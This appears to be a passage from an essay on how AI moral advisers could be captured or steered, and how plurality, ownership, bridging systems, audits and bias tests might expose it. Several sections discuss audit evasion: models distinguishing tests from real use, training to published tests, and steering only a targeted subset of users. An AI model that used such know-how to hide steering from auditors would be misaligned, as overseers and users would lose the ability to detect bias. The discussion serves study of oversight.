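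*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in only 13.6%, and other answers mentioned pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the earlier study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. When they took pairs of answers that gave different ideas in reply to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above the earlier study's threshold for convergence. The earlier study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. But neither study measured how similar human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude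 that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one. They also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten AI models, five American and five Chinese, favoured when choosing advice. The models were given 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on matters such as work, money and family. They chose among responses written for the study, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. How often the models favoured each value correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of 47 human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

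These figures compare each model's overall mix of values, so two models with the same mix could still disagree about many particular dilemmas. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance added more variation to the human results than to the models' results. The models' average mix also correlated at 0.99 with the average human mix, so the models may be alike because they resemble the average American participant rather than because they share unusual values.

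Low and colleagues found a similar pattern on Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for their users. Some users connect agents they run elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. The opinions those agents wrote were about as similar to one another (0.747) as those of the site's own agents (0.745). *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that separately trained models might converge because they share a basic design and a training objective, and because their developers fine-tune them in overlapping ways.

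None of this is evidence of capture, and similarity could make capture easier to detect. If unsteered models usually give similar answers, a model that someone has steered should stand out. But comparison can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, adds that models trained on the same data give outsiders a shared target. Companies already sell services that help businesses appear in ChatGPT's answers, and an interest group could flood the web with moral arguments in the same way. Such a group would not control the models, but it could steer many of them at once without paying their owners.

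Suppose five advisers each judge a factual claim correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If three of them always repeat one base model and the other two repeat another, the majority always follows the first base model and is right only 80% of the time. A user would do better to compare the two base models and investigate further when they disagree. If the two models' errors are independent, they agree on 68% of claims and are right about 94% of those.

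### Laws and favours that reach every supplier

A government that can legislate can control many advisers with one law instead of bribing each of them. If passing and enforcing that law costs 30, controlling five advisers costs 30, and controlling fifty costs roughly the same. In 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese app store. The apps had different owners, but they all depended on a store that had to obey the Chinese government.

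Favours can work the same way. In one version of Besley and Prat's model, the government offers friendly outlets interviews with the prime minister instead of money. An interview is worth less when every outlet has one, so having more outlets still makes capture harder. But a promise of lenient regulation keeps its value when others receive it too. If leniency is worth 12 to each company and being the only honest adviser is worth 10, a government could win over any number of companies with the same promise.

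Advisers in other countries add real protection against such a law, because their owners answer to a different government. But they only help people who can reach them and want to use them, and in Chen and Yang's experiment with students in Beijing, access alone was not enough.

### Whether people compare advisers

There is little good evidence on how often people put the same moral question to several chatbots, but news habits suggest that many may rely mainly on one. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online and found that 78% got most of the news they read from a single publication. People may be more willing to consult several chatbots than several publications, since asking a second chatbot is easy.

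If a few journalists and hobbyists compared different advisers' answers and published what they found, they could warn everyone else. They would more easily catch a bias that affects all users than one that appears only in conversations with, say, undecided voters over 60. An app could also send each question to two advisers on different base models and highlight where their reasons differ, so that users could compare them without extra effort. The app's maker would then become a controller too, because it would choose which differences to highlight.

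### Koralus's case for decentralised truth-seeking

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks competition is not enough and users should own their advisers. He objects to central control even when the controller means well. He mainly criticises nudges, which change how people encounter a choice but leave their options open, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Governments have so far nudged people on a limited number of decisions. An AI agent that helps with every decision could nudge people constantly, and Koralus fears this would become a soft form of totalitarianism.

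He argues that personalised nudges are especially hard to contest. If one shopper sees a health warning on a sugary drink and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss or complain about. He also asks who would buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. People would presumably have such an agent only if someone else controlled it.

Koralus cares less about whether a particular nudge is correct than about whether it weakens people's ability to adapt. He argues that science and markets correct themselves because many people try different things and respond to what they find, without a central body setting prices or deciding what scientists believe. A central adviser would guide everyone's choices using one view of the world, leaving people fewer chances to discover that the view is wrong. For example, a default pension plan may suit most employees today,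 but those who never think about pensions will be slower to react when conditions change.

Defenders of nudging, most prominently the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reply that some influence is inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus compares this to claiming that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, even though many old towns grew street by street without a planner. He accepts that people need defaults, since nobody can think about everything, but denies that this entitles a central body to choose them for its own purposes.

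Koralus proposes an adviser that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, raising the questions that any defensible view has to withstand without trying to win the student over to a particular view. He says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for questioning) if it would stay the same whichever relevant questions the student considered. A student can reach this equilibrium and still disagree with the tutor. Communities of inquirers would develop and share sets of important questions, and each user would choose which communities to learn from. The user would own the adviser, nobody else could change it without permission, and its makers would compete in an open market.

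This would make secret changes by a distant owner much harder. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and a controller could steer Ruth by supplying only questions that trouble supporters of assisted dying. Koralus accepts that asking questions can be manipulative and that no inquiry can fully settle which ones are appropriate. He relies on communities to work this out over time. Scientists manage this partly because experiments can produce evidence against any school of thought, but moral communities rarely face such a test. A market in sets of questions could also sort people as the market for news does, with each group buying questions it can easily answer from its existing views.

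### Owning and governing the tool

The simplest way for a user to control her own AI adviser is to download a model and run it at home. Its developer then can't change it or see her conversations, and she can write her own system prompt. But the model keeps whatever leanings the developer trained into it, as well as any errors that a later version would have corrected. Koralus suggests that users could keep their personal data and sets of questions under their own control while sending harder work to outside models. They would then depend on the developers of those models again.

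Even people who run their own models depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Chip suppliers, and governments that restrict chip exports, can decide who is able to train or run a large model, though a supplier can't easily alter a model's answers about euthanasia. A government could use this power to prevent rivals to an AI adviser it favours from appearing, or to demand changes to a model as a condition of supplying chips.

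A community can also tune a shared adviser to its own values. This protects its members from capture by a distant company but exposes them to capture by their own leaders. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. They blocked critics and slanted articles towards a nationalist version of history, for example by playing down a concentration camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime. Readers could compare the articles with other Wikipedias in closely related languages, and editors from the wider Wikipedia community eventually helped to end the group's control. An independent local adviser might have no similar advisers to compare it with and no outside body able to intervene.

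Letting all users vote on how an adviser works would spread control more widely, but few may take part. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to obey the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 of roughly a billion users voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Facebook went ahead, and one of the changes abolished the votes. A threshold low enough to make such a vote binding could let a small group take control. With the same turnout, a tool with 100 million users would get about 67,000 votes, so an organised group of 34,000 could decide what it tells everyone.

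Some online projects sell votes, which makes capture easier. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to get a two-thirds majority in Beanstalk, a finance project governed by its users, and voted to transfer the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Giving each person one vote would prevent this, but only if the organisers can tell which voters are real people.

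Fake accounts are the most general threat to decentralised control. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public about internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of which New York's attorney general later found to be fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of the fakes. The computer scientist John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted central authority to check identities, one party can practically always pose as many users. A decentralised tool may therefore need a central register of its users, and whoever runs the register can decide who gets a vote.

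### Bridging systems

Bridging systems try to make organised voting less effective by rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. Its published method fits the ratings to a formula:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

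The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so X doesn't need to ask about their politics. In the standard version, X displays a note only if its helpfulness score is at least about 0.40. Suppose that three-quarters of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest −1, and that the first two terms add up to 0.3 for everyone. The majority gives one note 0.95 and the minority gives it 0.15, while both groups give a second note 0.75. Both notes average 0.75. But X displays only the second, which has a helpfulness score of 0.45. The first scores 0.25 because the formula attributes much of its support to viewpoint.

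Polis, the website that Bowling Green used, sorts participants into groups that vote alike, then scores each statement by multiplying together the groups' rates of agreement with it. With two groups, a statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group agree with it, but 0.18 if 90% of one and 20% of the other do. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this measure when they asked Americans to choose rules for a chatbot, so it could also help a community choose its adviser's principles.

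Both systems make capture harder because a controller needs support from more than one side, but neither prevents it. On Community Notes, fake accounts could spend weeks rating like members of the opposing side and then endorse a note that the controller wants X to display. On Polis, enough organised accounts voting alike could form a third group. If 5% of that group agreed with the first statement and 95% with the second, the scores would become 0.018 and 0.171, and the second statement, which is the divisive one, would win.

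The owner can also change the rules. In February 2025 Musk complained that governments and the traditional media were gaming Community Notes and said he would fix it. X publishes the system's code and data, which makes such changes easier to notice, but the volunteers who rate notes can't veto them.

Another drawback of bridging for moral reflection is that it favours whatever the main factions already accept. In a country where both parties tolerated slavery, bridging would have worked against an early opponent of it, and today it would work against an unpopular view that later generations might recognise as correct. An adviser that uses bridging to choose its principles should still tell users about arguments that failed to win wide support.

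### When plurality works, and what it may cost

Having many tools works best against a controller that has to buy or pressure each supplier separately and wants to mislead people about something others can check. A hospital, for example, could consult two AI advisers on questions of consent, chosen for their different base models, owners and home countries. If both missed an important consideration, a patient or staff member might still raise it. When regulators review a merger between AI developers, they could ask how many independent base models would be left, even if the merged company promised to keep several chatbots with different names.

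Having many AI advisers protects much less well against capture when most people already share the bias or when one government can compel every supplier. It also does little for people who never leave an adviser that flatters them. Adding more advisers of the same kind would not help in any of these cases. A publicly funded adviser required to present unpopular arguments might help against a shared bias, but the government funding it could end up controlling it.

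Separate advisers may also leave citizens less able to reason together. Koralus objects that personalised nudges deprive people of a common experience, but the same could happen under his proposal if everyone's adviser drew on different sets of questions. Suppose two congregations meet to discuss shelter for homeless people. One congregation's adviser has always framed the issue as one of property and order, while the other's has framed it as one of rescue. Members might arrive with well-rehearsed arguments but no shared list of the considerations that matter. A common list would help them, but whoever kept it would have some power over both congregations.

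Diversity makes lock-in less likely, because when one community makes a mistake, others remain free to avoid it. Whether that justifies some loss of common ground depends largely on whether people can leave. An adult who distrusts her congregation's AI adviser can try another, but the existence of other advisers makes little difference to a teenager whose parents and school allow only that one.

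## Whether open tools and outside audits expose steering

A teenager whose school permits only one AI moral adviser is safer if outsiders can inspect that AI. How much outsiders can learn depends on which parts of it the controller publishes and on whether people can agree on what an unbiased adviser would look like.

### What a controller can publish

| Published | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
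|---|---|---|
| Principles | Whether answers fit the stated aims | Whether training followed them |
| System prompt | What each line does to the answers | Leanings from training, and any instructions the company left out |
| Training data | Which views the model met often or rarely | How much any text influenced a given answer |
| Weights | How the model responds to any number of tests | Why it leans as it does, and whether users get the same copy |
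| Log of changes | When the tool changed and who approved it | Changes that nobody recorded |

Researchers who have a system prompt can delete a line and see how the answers change, as researchers did with Grok's, but this tests only that prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompt for its own Claude app. However, its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) notes that businesses building on the model can configure it to reflect their own values. An outsider who has read Anthropic's prompt therefore knows little about an adviser that a hospital or church has built on Claude.

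Few developers publish their training data, though the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. Searching billions of pages of this data may not reveal much, because a controller can steer a model with a small set of examples at the end of training. Mind Matters (2024) reports that Rozado, who built RightWingGPT, found that this takes little data. An auditor would learn more from the fine-tuning examples and the instructions given to raters.

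Published weights let outsiders ask a model the same question 10,000 times, keep old versions for comparison and test it without the developer knowing. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet determine a model's moral leanings by reading them. An auditor might find that a model usually puts the objections to assisted dying first, but be unable to tell whether someone trained it to do so or the pattern came from its training text. Weights are good evidence of a model's effect, but capture also requires intent, for which they are poor evidence.

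Publishing a model's weights also doesn't prove that users are talking to that model. The company could run a different model, or the same one with a hidden prompt. Outsiders can ask the published model and the company's service the same questions, but differences in the answers might come from web search or some other innocent setting. Special hardware can certify what software a server has loaded. Apple uses this method for its cloud AI service and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A company offering a moral adviser could do the same, but certification would show only that the server had loaded the published software, which might itself be biased.

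The best evidence of intent would be a log of who asked for each change and why. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to consult the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the document, and to announce publicly when it overrides either of them. Controllers can leave embarrassing changes out of a log, but sending each entry to an outside body on the day of the change would stop them from rewriting it later.

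### What developers promise

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views. Anthropic has also trained its models on traits such as avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, highlights a clause that tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec requires ChatGPT to be objective by default and prohibits using OpenAI's models to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

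The constitution's clause on power protects users less than it seems to. Outsiders can test whether Claude refuses invented requests, for instance by posing as a minister who wants covert propaganda, but they can't observe how it would respond to a real order inside Anthropic. A controller who wanted to tilt Claude's moral advice could also do so without Claude's help by retraining the model, and the constitution asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to retrain it.

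Vague wording makes promises harder to verify. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Auditors could then work from treaties and court rulings, though these leave much room for argument on questions such as assisted dying.

Anthropic concedes that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has published a way to measure how well its own models follow its equivalent document, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the answer and a short marking guide, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking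 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the tests are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The tests are simple everyday requests that don't try to trick the model, and there are fewer than three per clause. A model could pass nearly all of them and still steer users heavily on euthanasia.

### Choosing a baseline

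Auditors can measure bias only against some idea of a fair answer, and people who disagree about a moral question often disagree about what a fair answer would be. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. Auditors could define a fair answer in at least four ways.

An auditor can test a model with mirrored requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. The model passes if both essays are equally thorough and well supported. The test's main attraction is that the auditor doesn't have to judge which side is right. This is also its weakness, because a model that argued equally well for and against letting parents beat their children would pass.

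Stray proposes what he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer, and average their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. From what remains, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

gap = |approval on one side − approval on the other side|

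Without the discarding step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,434 Americans, 20 issues and 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Each participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. Answers with one short paragraph for each side had an average approval of 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, and came closest to the target on 12 of the 20 issues. People gave about 0.75 to answers written entirely from their own side, so on average they approved of balanced answers only slightly less.

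On abortion it cost much more. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-paragraph answer than for one written from their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to the other side's appearance in the answer at all. Equal treatment and equal approval can then point to different answers, as these invented figures show:

| Answer on abortion | Pro-choice approval | Pro-life approval | Gap |
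|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph for each side | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Longer paragraph for the pro-life side | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

An auditor who wants equal treatment will prefer an answer about abortion that gives both sides equal paragraphs, and will find one with a longer pro-life paragraph tilted towards the pro-life side. An auditor who wants equal approval will prefer the second answer and find the first tilted towards the pro-choice side. A controller with pro-life sympathies could apply equal approval to abortion and equal treatment to everything else, and truthfully cite a respectable standard each time. Companies should therefore have to name their standard before they see the results.

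How much approval proves also depends on who gives it. Nobody can survey farm animals or future generations about an answer that concerns them. Approval from raters whom a controller has already steered proves little, and raters can't object when an answer omits an argument they have never heard.

A panel of experts could catch such omissions by listing the considerations a good answer should cover. But somebody has to choose the panel, which again raises McGrath's problem of identifying moral experts. Palliative care doctors and disability scholars would probably write different lists for assisted dying.

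The remaining option is to compare a model with its own earlier versions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed much in response to shifting politics in Washington. This method misses any tilt that was there from the start, and it can't distinguish a correction from steering. It is probably still the most useful of the four for detecting capture, because it doesn't require agreement on where the centre lies. If a model's answers on one moral question change sharply without new evidence or an announcement, investigators can ask the company about that specific change.

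### What recent tests found

In the best-known recent test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, with personalisation off. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable.

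The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok. Google's Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time, and was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory to gain resources. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

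*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models while removing its restrictions one at a time. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell at each stage:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
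| Fringe questions removed as well | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The Post's prompt also told models not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have encouraged one-sided argument, although the difference was within the margin of error. Bias findings have depended on such details before. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes an earlier study whose result largely reversed when a critic changed the order in which the model was asked about Democrats and Republicans.

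The longer answers are closer to ordinary use, but the short ones may show which arguments a model puts first when it has room for only a few. The replication also scored which side each answer favoured, and found that 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although 81% of them included arguments from both sides. The figure for Claude was 30%. Checking only whether both sides appear would miss most of this preference, and a careful controller would make sure that both sides appeared.

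The laboratories' own tests are larger. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and found that such prompts can noticeably affect the result. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs, its grades matched Claude's on 92% of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed replies that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic has published the test, so anyone can rerun it with a different grader.

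OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to check the answers for five faults, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that inflamed the user's stance. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias.

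That percentage covers all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so the estimate would allow up to 1.8 million biased replies a week. Only OpenAI can check the estimate, because nobody else has the conversations. The evaluation also left out web search and the choice of sources.

Outside pressure may influence what the laboratories look for. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies faced the Trump administration's procurement rules and complaints of bias that could become serious business risks. Such a company has more reason to search for a liberal tilt than for, say, a tendency to play down the interests of animals.

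Independent researchers have found political leanings too. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives, with the largest gap for GPT (0.72 against 0.60). Grok's averages were nearly equal (0.61 and 0.60), but only because it favoured the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action and the conservative side on deportation and transgender athletes. An auditor who reported only the averages would have missed these leanings, even though a controller may care about a single issue.

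In the Post's test, Grok gave a wholly right-leaning answer on trans rights that matches Musk's public position. The Decoder infers from this that someone intervened deliberately. One matching answer is a reason to investigate, but it can't establish who changed the model or why.

Flash.gr's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα* reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in which 19 models described 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages, then rated how favourable their own descriptions were. Western models tended to describe figures associated with human rights more favourably, while Chinese models tended to favour those associated with state stability. The researchers consider full neutrality practically impossible and recommend telling users about a model's leanings instead of imposing limits on them.

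### Long private conversations

These tests mostly examine single replies to political questions. Ruth, however, may talk to her adviser for months about her father's illness before she asks how to vote, and many moral questions have no party position to measure an answer against. A left–right test would not reveal that an adviser kept urging people to forgive their relatives or always put duty to employers before duty to friends.

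Some developers now test longer exchanges. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model, describes new multi-turn tests of election integrity. Opus 5 produced fewer failed or borderline responses on these tests than its predecessor. Vetto, a company with its own benchmark for long political conversations, warns that a model's political leanings may distort its judgment of what is neutral, and that human and AI judges can share that distortion.

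A controller could also steer only some users. Suppose half of an adviser's answers on assisted dying put the objections first, and the controller raises this to 55%. An auditor would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the controller steers only one user in 20 and the auditor doesn't know which, the average moves by 0.25 percentage points, and the auditor needs about 630,000 answers from each period. An auditor who correctly guessed that the targets were undecided voters could create accounts posing as them, and 1,600 answers from each period would again be enough.

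Auditors could learn more from real conversations that users agree to share. A standing panel of volunteers, like the users in the Princeton audit, could ask the same moral questions every month. But volunteers may differ from other users, and few people will share the conversations in which they are most easily influenced. Ordinary testing may also miss deliberately concealed aims, especially because a model can often distinguish a test from real use, as Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

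### The costs of openness and the capture of auditors

Anyone with a model's weights can retune it, give it a friendly name and offer it as an impartial adviser, and the original developer can't withdraw the copies. If a test is published, a company can train its model to do well on those questions. Auditors can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but the public then has to trust the auditors about questions it has never seen.

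Even with open tools, most users would have to trust somebody, because few people can run a large model or judge a statistical comparison of two versions. Openness helps them only if someone competent checks the model and reports honestly. Controllers can influence an audit by paying for it, by granting or refusing access, or by choosing an auditor whose baseline suits them. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has published an audit that combines four measures of political bias into one result. Its measurements may be sound, but a think tank with different politics might combine them differently. Lack of time also weakens audits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that outside testers of that model had only days, and that most of Anthropic's published evaluation consisted of Claude assessing Claude.

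Pollution control offers evidence on how to protect auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

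Random assignment and central payment would work for AI audits as well, though someone would have to oversee whoever ran the fund. Repeating the measurements is harder. A second team can rerun the same moral questions and catch invented results, but it can't measure what a fair answer would have been. One way around this is to have auditors with opposed convictions test the same model. If a Catholic group and a humanist group both found that its answers on assisted dying had moved towards one side since the spring, the public could believe them without deciding which group was right on the issue. But neither group is likely to notice that an argument is missing if both would rather leave it out.

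## Whether better reflection is still worth promoting if it can be captured

Competition and outside audits lower the risk that someone will capture an AI moral adviser, but they don't eliminate it. People who fund, build or recommend these tools have to judge whether the better reflection they hope for is worth the remaining risk.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument that people with any moral view should want better reflection has three premises and a conclusion:

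1. People who hold a moral view either think the best reasons support it or suspect that it may be wrong.
2. If everyone's conclusions depended more on reasons, confident people could expect others to come round to their view, and doubtful people could expect to find their errors.
3. Better deliberation tools make people's conclusions depend more on reasons.
4. People with any moral view therefore have reason to promote better deliberation tools.

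Capture makes the third premise false. Users' conclusions then depend on what the controller wants, and a more capable tool may only strengthen that dependence. A defender can reply that captured reflection isn't better reflection, so better reflection is still worth promoting. That is true, but people can only fund it indirectly, through tools that somebody will control. Limiting the premise to tools that nobody captures would protect it from this objection, but the conclusion would then depend on how likely capture is.

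The first premise does not apply to everyone. People who hold a moral view out of loyalty or religious obedience may regard open-ended doubt about it as a fault, and they have little reason to want an AI tool for moral deliberation, even an honest one.

The second premise overstates how far reflection brings people together. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way each goes, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have separated them. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may not last. They agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. With advanced technology, a life designed for pleasure might have little in common with one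 designed to satisfy a person's preferences.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI could help settle that. A confident believer can therefore hope that free reflection will correct other people's factual mistakes, but she shouldn't count on it to convert them.

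Moral doubt is a good reason to want reflection even if reflection doesn't lead people to agree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money could do but not whether she is obliged to give it away. An honest adviser could help her whether or not other people agreed with her. But she is also easy to steer, because she has no settled answer to check the advice against.

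### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose free reflection would improve a society by G, captured reflection would make it worse by L, and the probability of capture is p. Promoting the tools pays if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as

p < G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 40, promotion pays only when the risk of capture is below 20%.

L could well be larger than G. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. Good values might be locked in too, which would increase G. But a society that reflects freely leaves its conclusions open to revision, and a later controller could still capture it. A controller, by contrast, will try to prevent any correction. If L were 90, the acceptable risk would fall to 10%.

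The risk also builds up over time. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work on ethics before making irreversible decisions. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that this would give amoral actors more time to seize power. Some versions would last a thousand years or more. To keep the total risk below 20% over a thousand years, the annual risk would have to stay below about 0.022%, or 1 in 4,500.

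### People who will use AI anyway

This calculation compares a society that has moral advisers with one that has none. But people already ask chatbots for moral advice and will go on doing so, so promoters should compare their tools with whatever people would otherwise use. Suppose half the population relies on existing tools, which carry a 30% risk of capture, and that the tools affect only those who rely on them. The expected value is

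0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40) = −2.5

Better tools would probably be safer, but they would also attract more users:

| Tools | Share of people relying on them | Risk of capture | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 50% | 30% | −2.5 |
| Slightly safer, many more users | 90% | 28% | −3.6 |
| Safer, many more users | 90% | 25% | −2.25 |
| Safer, same number of users | 50% | 25% | −1.25 |

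With 90% of people relying on the tools, the risk has to fall below about 25.6% for the change to be worthwhile. Cutting it to 28% makes things worse, because the effect of the extra users outweighs the extra safety. Cutting it to 25% is an improvement, even though that is above the 20% limit from the simpler calculation.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Every new user adds expected harm while the risk of capture is above 20%, and expected benefit once it is below. Above 20%, promoters do most good by making existing tools safer or by persuading users of more dangerous tools to switch.

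However, a tool with more users is worth more to a controller, so wider reliance may raise the risk by attracting people who want to capture it. If growth to 90% of the population pushed the risk back up from 25% to 27%, the expected value would be −3.15, worse than with the existing tools. People who never use a tool can also pick up its slant from those who do, which would increase both G and L.

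### How the answer depends on one's moral view

People who share the controller's moral views gain from capture, judged by their own values. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an apparent moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear. Someone who agrees may find it hard to regret a chatbot that quietly turns its users against meat, especially since chickens cannot argue for themselves and people would kill tens of billions of them during each year of free reflection.

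People who value only outcomes don't object to capture in itself, so they have to ask whose values will win. Some think the answer hardly matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. These readers thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable and come to want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, because people who reflect may reach different conclusions or have no interest in acting on them. Another reason for doubt, which Rose Hadshar of Forethought gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is that people who seize power may be especially likely to lack empathy.

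For people who value autonomy or fair procedure, capture is a loss even when it leads to the right conclusions. Hadshar imagines an enlightened welfare state in which a small group makes the decisions and everyone else lives comfortably. She thinks it would still be much worse than a society with proper representation and good deliberation. People who believe there are no moral truths to discover can also object to capture if they want to reach their values by a method they chose.

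An extension of the earlier figures shows how much these differences matter. Suppose capture by a rival still costs 40, but capture by an ally gains 20. Suppose also that people who value autonomy count any capture as a further loss of 30. The highest risk of capture at which each person should still promote the tools, compared with having none, is then:

| Expected controller | Values only outcomes | Also values autonomy |
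|---|---|---|
| Certainly a rival | 20% | 12.5% |
| Equally likely to be an ally or a rival | 50% | 20% |
| Certainly an ally | Any risk | 50% |

Someone who gave autonomy absolute priority would reject this kind of trade-off. She might also think less of an honest adviser if its users simply accepted its verdicts.

### Not knowing who will hold control

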